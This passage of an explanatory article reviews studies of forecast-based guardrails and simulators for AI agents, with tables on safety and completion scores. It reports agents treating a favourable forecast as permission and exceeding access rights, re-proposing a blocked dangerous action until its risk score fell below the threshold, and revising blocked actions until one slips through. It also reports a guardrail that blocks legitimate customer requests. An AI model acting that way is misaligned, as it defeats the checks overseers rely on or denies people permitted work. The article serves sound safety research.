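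Enforced checks raised all four digital safety scores, a better result than the paper's title suggests. Gemini's 2.7-point gain may be chance, however, because Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in separate sets of runs without forecasts, with no change to the guardrail. In the household tasks, enforced checks clearly helped only Gemini. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse with them, or slightly better excluding tasks whose safety the benchmark couldn't determine.

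The checks also lowered the task completion score on digital tasks by 8.4 points for GLM-5.3 Flash, 4.7 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.2 for Qwen3.5-27B, but barely changed it for Gemini. They increased average token use per digital task from about 135,000 to 850,000, and roughly tripled it in household tasks.

Optional forecasts were less useful. Agents requested them in 25% to 47% of digital runs and in at most 16% of household runs. After a forecast in digital runs, they changed their next action about 90% of the time, but the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one in at most 20% of cases.

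Some agents also treated a favorable forecast as permission. In one run, an agent asked for a forecast about a compliance report it was about to submit. According to the forecast, the report contained no private data and the risk was zero, so the agent submitted it. The benchmark still recorded a violation because the agent had exceeded its access rights, which predicting the report's contents wasn't enough to reveal.

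In a household task, the guardrail correctly stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and advised it to switch off the strip. The simulation didn't allow the strip to be switched off, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor predicted the same danger but now rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

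### Forecasts of later risks

Zhao and colleagues separately tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs. Given a run's history and a proposed action, each model predicted whether that action or a specific later one would violate a safety rule. The test covered up to six actions in digital work and three in household tasks.

Several models detected a much smaller share of risky actions beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Most actions are safe, so a model can be right most of the time while missing many risks. Giving models the full safety rules often helped them detect more risks. Qwen-AgentWorld, which Alibaba trained to predict what environments return, performed comparatively well over longer sequences when it predicted each later risk directly.

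To forecast whether an agent's fifth action will be unsafe, a model has to predict which actions the agent will choose as well as what those actions will do. A model that perfectly predicted the effects of each action could therefore still fail at these longer forecasts. The results matter for guardrails that try to foresee harm several steps ahead, but they don't measure how well a model predicts the effects of the next action, such as which file an `mv` command will overwrite.

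### Does the content of the forecast matter?

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts behind the enforced checks in the digital tasks. In the "irrelevant" version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text. In the "inverted" version, they reversed the forecast, so the guardrail blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. They also tested a "sandbox" version, which ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the current state and checked the real result against the safety rules.

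| Feedback to Qwen3.5-27B | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues' experiment only partly supports their conclusion that safety can improve without faithful use of a forecast's content. In four of the five altered versions, including the one with an irrelevant explanation, the guardrail still decided what to block using its original judgment of whether the action was risky. The agent could therefore do without a good explanation, but the guardrail still used the prediction. The effect of explanations also varied by model. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, removing the explanation, damaging its text or replacing it with unrelated text lowered both safety and completion.

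Only inversion changed the judgment itself, and completion fell sharply for all three models in this experiment. Gemini's safety score reached 100, but its completion score fell to 4.7. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without measuring how much useful work the agent does.

The sandbox condition comes closest to giving the agent a perfect prediction of one action. Compared with normal forecasts, it raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3 Flash, the safety score changed by less than a point. An agent that sees the correct result of one action can still misjudge it, as Claude Code sometimes did with YoloFS, or make a mistake in a later action.

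Training may help a guardrail use its forecasts. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained one model to forecast how a run would continue and to judge its safety from that forecast, rewarding forecasts that were accurate and led to correct judgments. With this guardrail, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long computer tasks. The rate was 16.3% when the forecast was withheld during the test, and 21.1% for a version trained without forecasting. Replacing the forecast with the true continuation lowered the rate only slightly, from 7.5% to 5.3%.

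### An exact simulator that agents ignored or misused

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of their environment, where they could try a move and see what would happen before acting. The predictions were always right, so any remaining problem lay in how the agents used them.

The researchers tested nine models that process images, including GPT-5 and models from the Llama 4 and Qwen2.5-VL families. The tasks were playing two puzzle games, navigating through rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. GPT-5 tried the simulator in 21% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%, while Llama 4 Maverick tried it in almost all of them.

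With the simulator available, average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator most, fell from 35% to 27%. Agents repeated the same simulations, kept planning without making progress, or misread the results. When Qian and colleagues required a simulation before every action, average success in all four tasks was lower than without the simulator.

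One encouraging result came from FrozenLake, a game in which the player must reach a goal without falling through the ice. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% with a simulator. A simulator may be most useful where a single wrong move is fatal and its result is easy to interpret.

These were visual tasks, and the study measured success rather than side effects. An agent may have trouble comparing two images of a room but no trouble understanding "this command will delete 12 files". Newer models may also use a simulator better than the ones tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. In Qian and colleagues' further tests on questions about images, the simulator was a video generator that sometimes made mistakes, so those results are weaker evidence about how agents use accurate predictions.

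### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate guardrail can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a guardrail catches 60% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 60 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
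| Harmless actions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

The guardrail classifies 9,465 of the 10,000 actions correctly, an accuracy of about 95%. But it misses 40 of the 100 harmful actions, and only 60 of its 555 warnings (11%) are correct. A program that never gave a warning would be 99% accurate but would prevent no harm. A person who had to review every warning might start approving the flagged actions without looking, because most of the warnings would be false.

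A guardrail may be more useful if it concentrates on actions with serious consequences. *CASEL* (2026) points out that a search and a bank transfer may both have a 20% chance of error, but the search is easy to repeat, while the transfer may be impossible to reverse. Suppose that 250 of the 10,000 actions are hard to undo, and that these include 50 of the 100 harmful ones. If the same guardrail checks only these 250 actions, it catches 30 harmful ones and gives 10 false alarms, so 75% of its warnings are correct. The 50 harmful actions that are easier to undo go unchecked, but somebody can reverse them if they notice in time. The guardrail also misses 20 harmful actions that are hard to undo, so actions of this kind may need a second check.

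Letting an agent revise a blocked action can make it more likely that a harmful action gets past the guardrail. If the agent proposes three versions of a harmful action, and the guardrail has an independent 60% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and the feedback may lead the agent to a safe alternative. But repeated attempts still favor actions whose risks the guardrail underestimates. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in planning.

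### A fair test of explicit effect models

Most of these experiments tested language models that forecast risks in ordinary text. They provide less evidence about explicit effect models, whose predictions other software could compare with protected facts, as Weld and Etzioni proposed. WorldAbduct comes closest to testing one, because it stores written rules and checks policies with code, but it also changes the agent's instructions and memory.

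An explicit model can also make an agent less useful. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) handwrote rules for which tools can undo the effects of others. Their guardrail blocks any action that it can't find a reliable enough way to undo. They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Task scores improved with the guardrail in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model on airline tasks, did worse in all three businesses, and its average score for the shop fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Customers often want changes that are hard to reverse, so blocking them all prevents legitimate work. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, the scores don't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented.

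A fair test would vary only the information the check uses and keep the acting model, the tasks, the protected facts and the number of allowed revisions the same.

| Information behind the check | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| No check | How much harm the agent causes by itself |
| The action and the policies, without predicted effects | Whether prediction adds anything to an ordinary review |
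| The environment's rules, as text for the agent to read | Whether a separate model is better than good documentation |
| A language model's forecast | Whether explicit rules do better than an implicit model |
| An explicit model's list of changes | How well the proposal itself works |
| The real changes, from an exact sandbox | How much a perfect model could help |
| A list of changes from some other action | Whether the content of the prediction matters |

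In the last condition, the software would have to base its decision on the wrong list. Otherwise the original prediction would still control what it blocks, as in most of Zhao and colleagues' altered versions. The researchers should also set each check to block the same share of harmless actions, because a stricter check can look safer just by blocking more actions. They should give an agent without a check as much computation as the others, since extra computation might help it too.

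The main result should be the number of tasks completed without harm, measured by comparing the full state before and after each run. Researchers should report permanent losses separately from changes that are easy to undo. They should also record the predicted changes, the decision to allow or block the action, any revised action and the actual changes. These records would show whether a failure came from a wrong prediction, an unrecognized harm, an ignored warning or a bad alternative. Some of the environments should have rules that are new to both the agent and the effect model.

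Testing whether a check reduces harm takes many more tasks than most of these studies used. If a check cut the share of tasks in which the agent causes harm from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 tasks in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a drop from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 in each.
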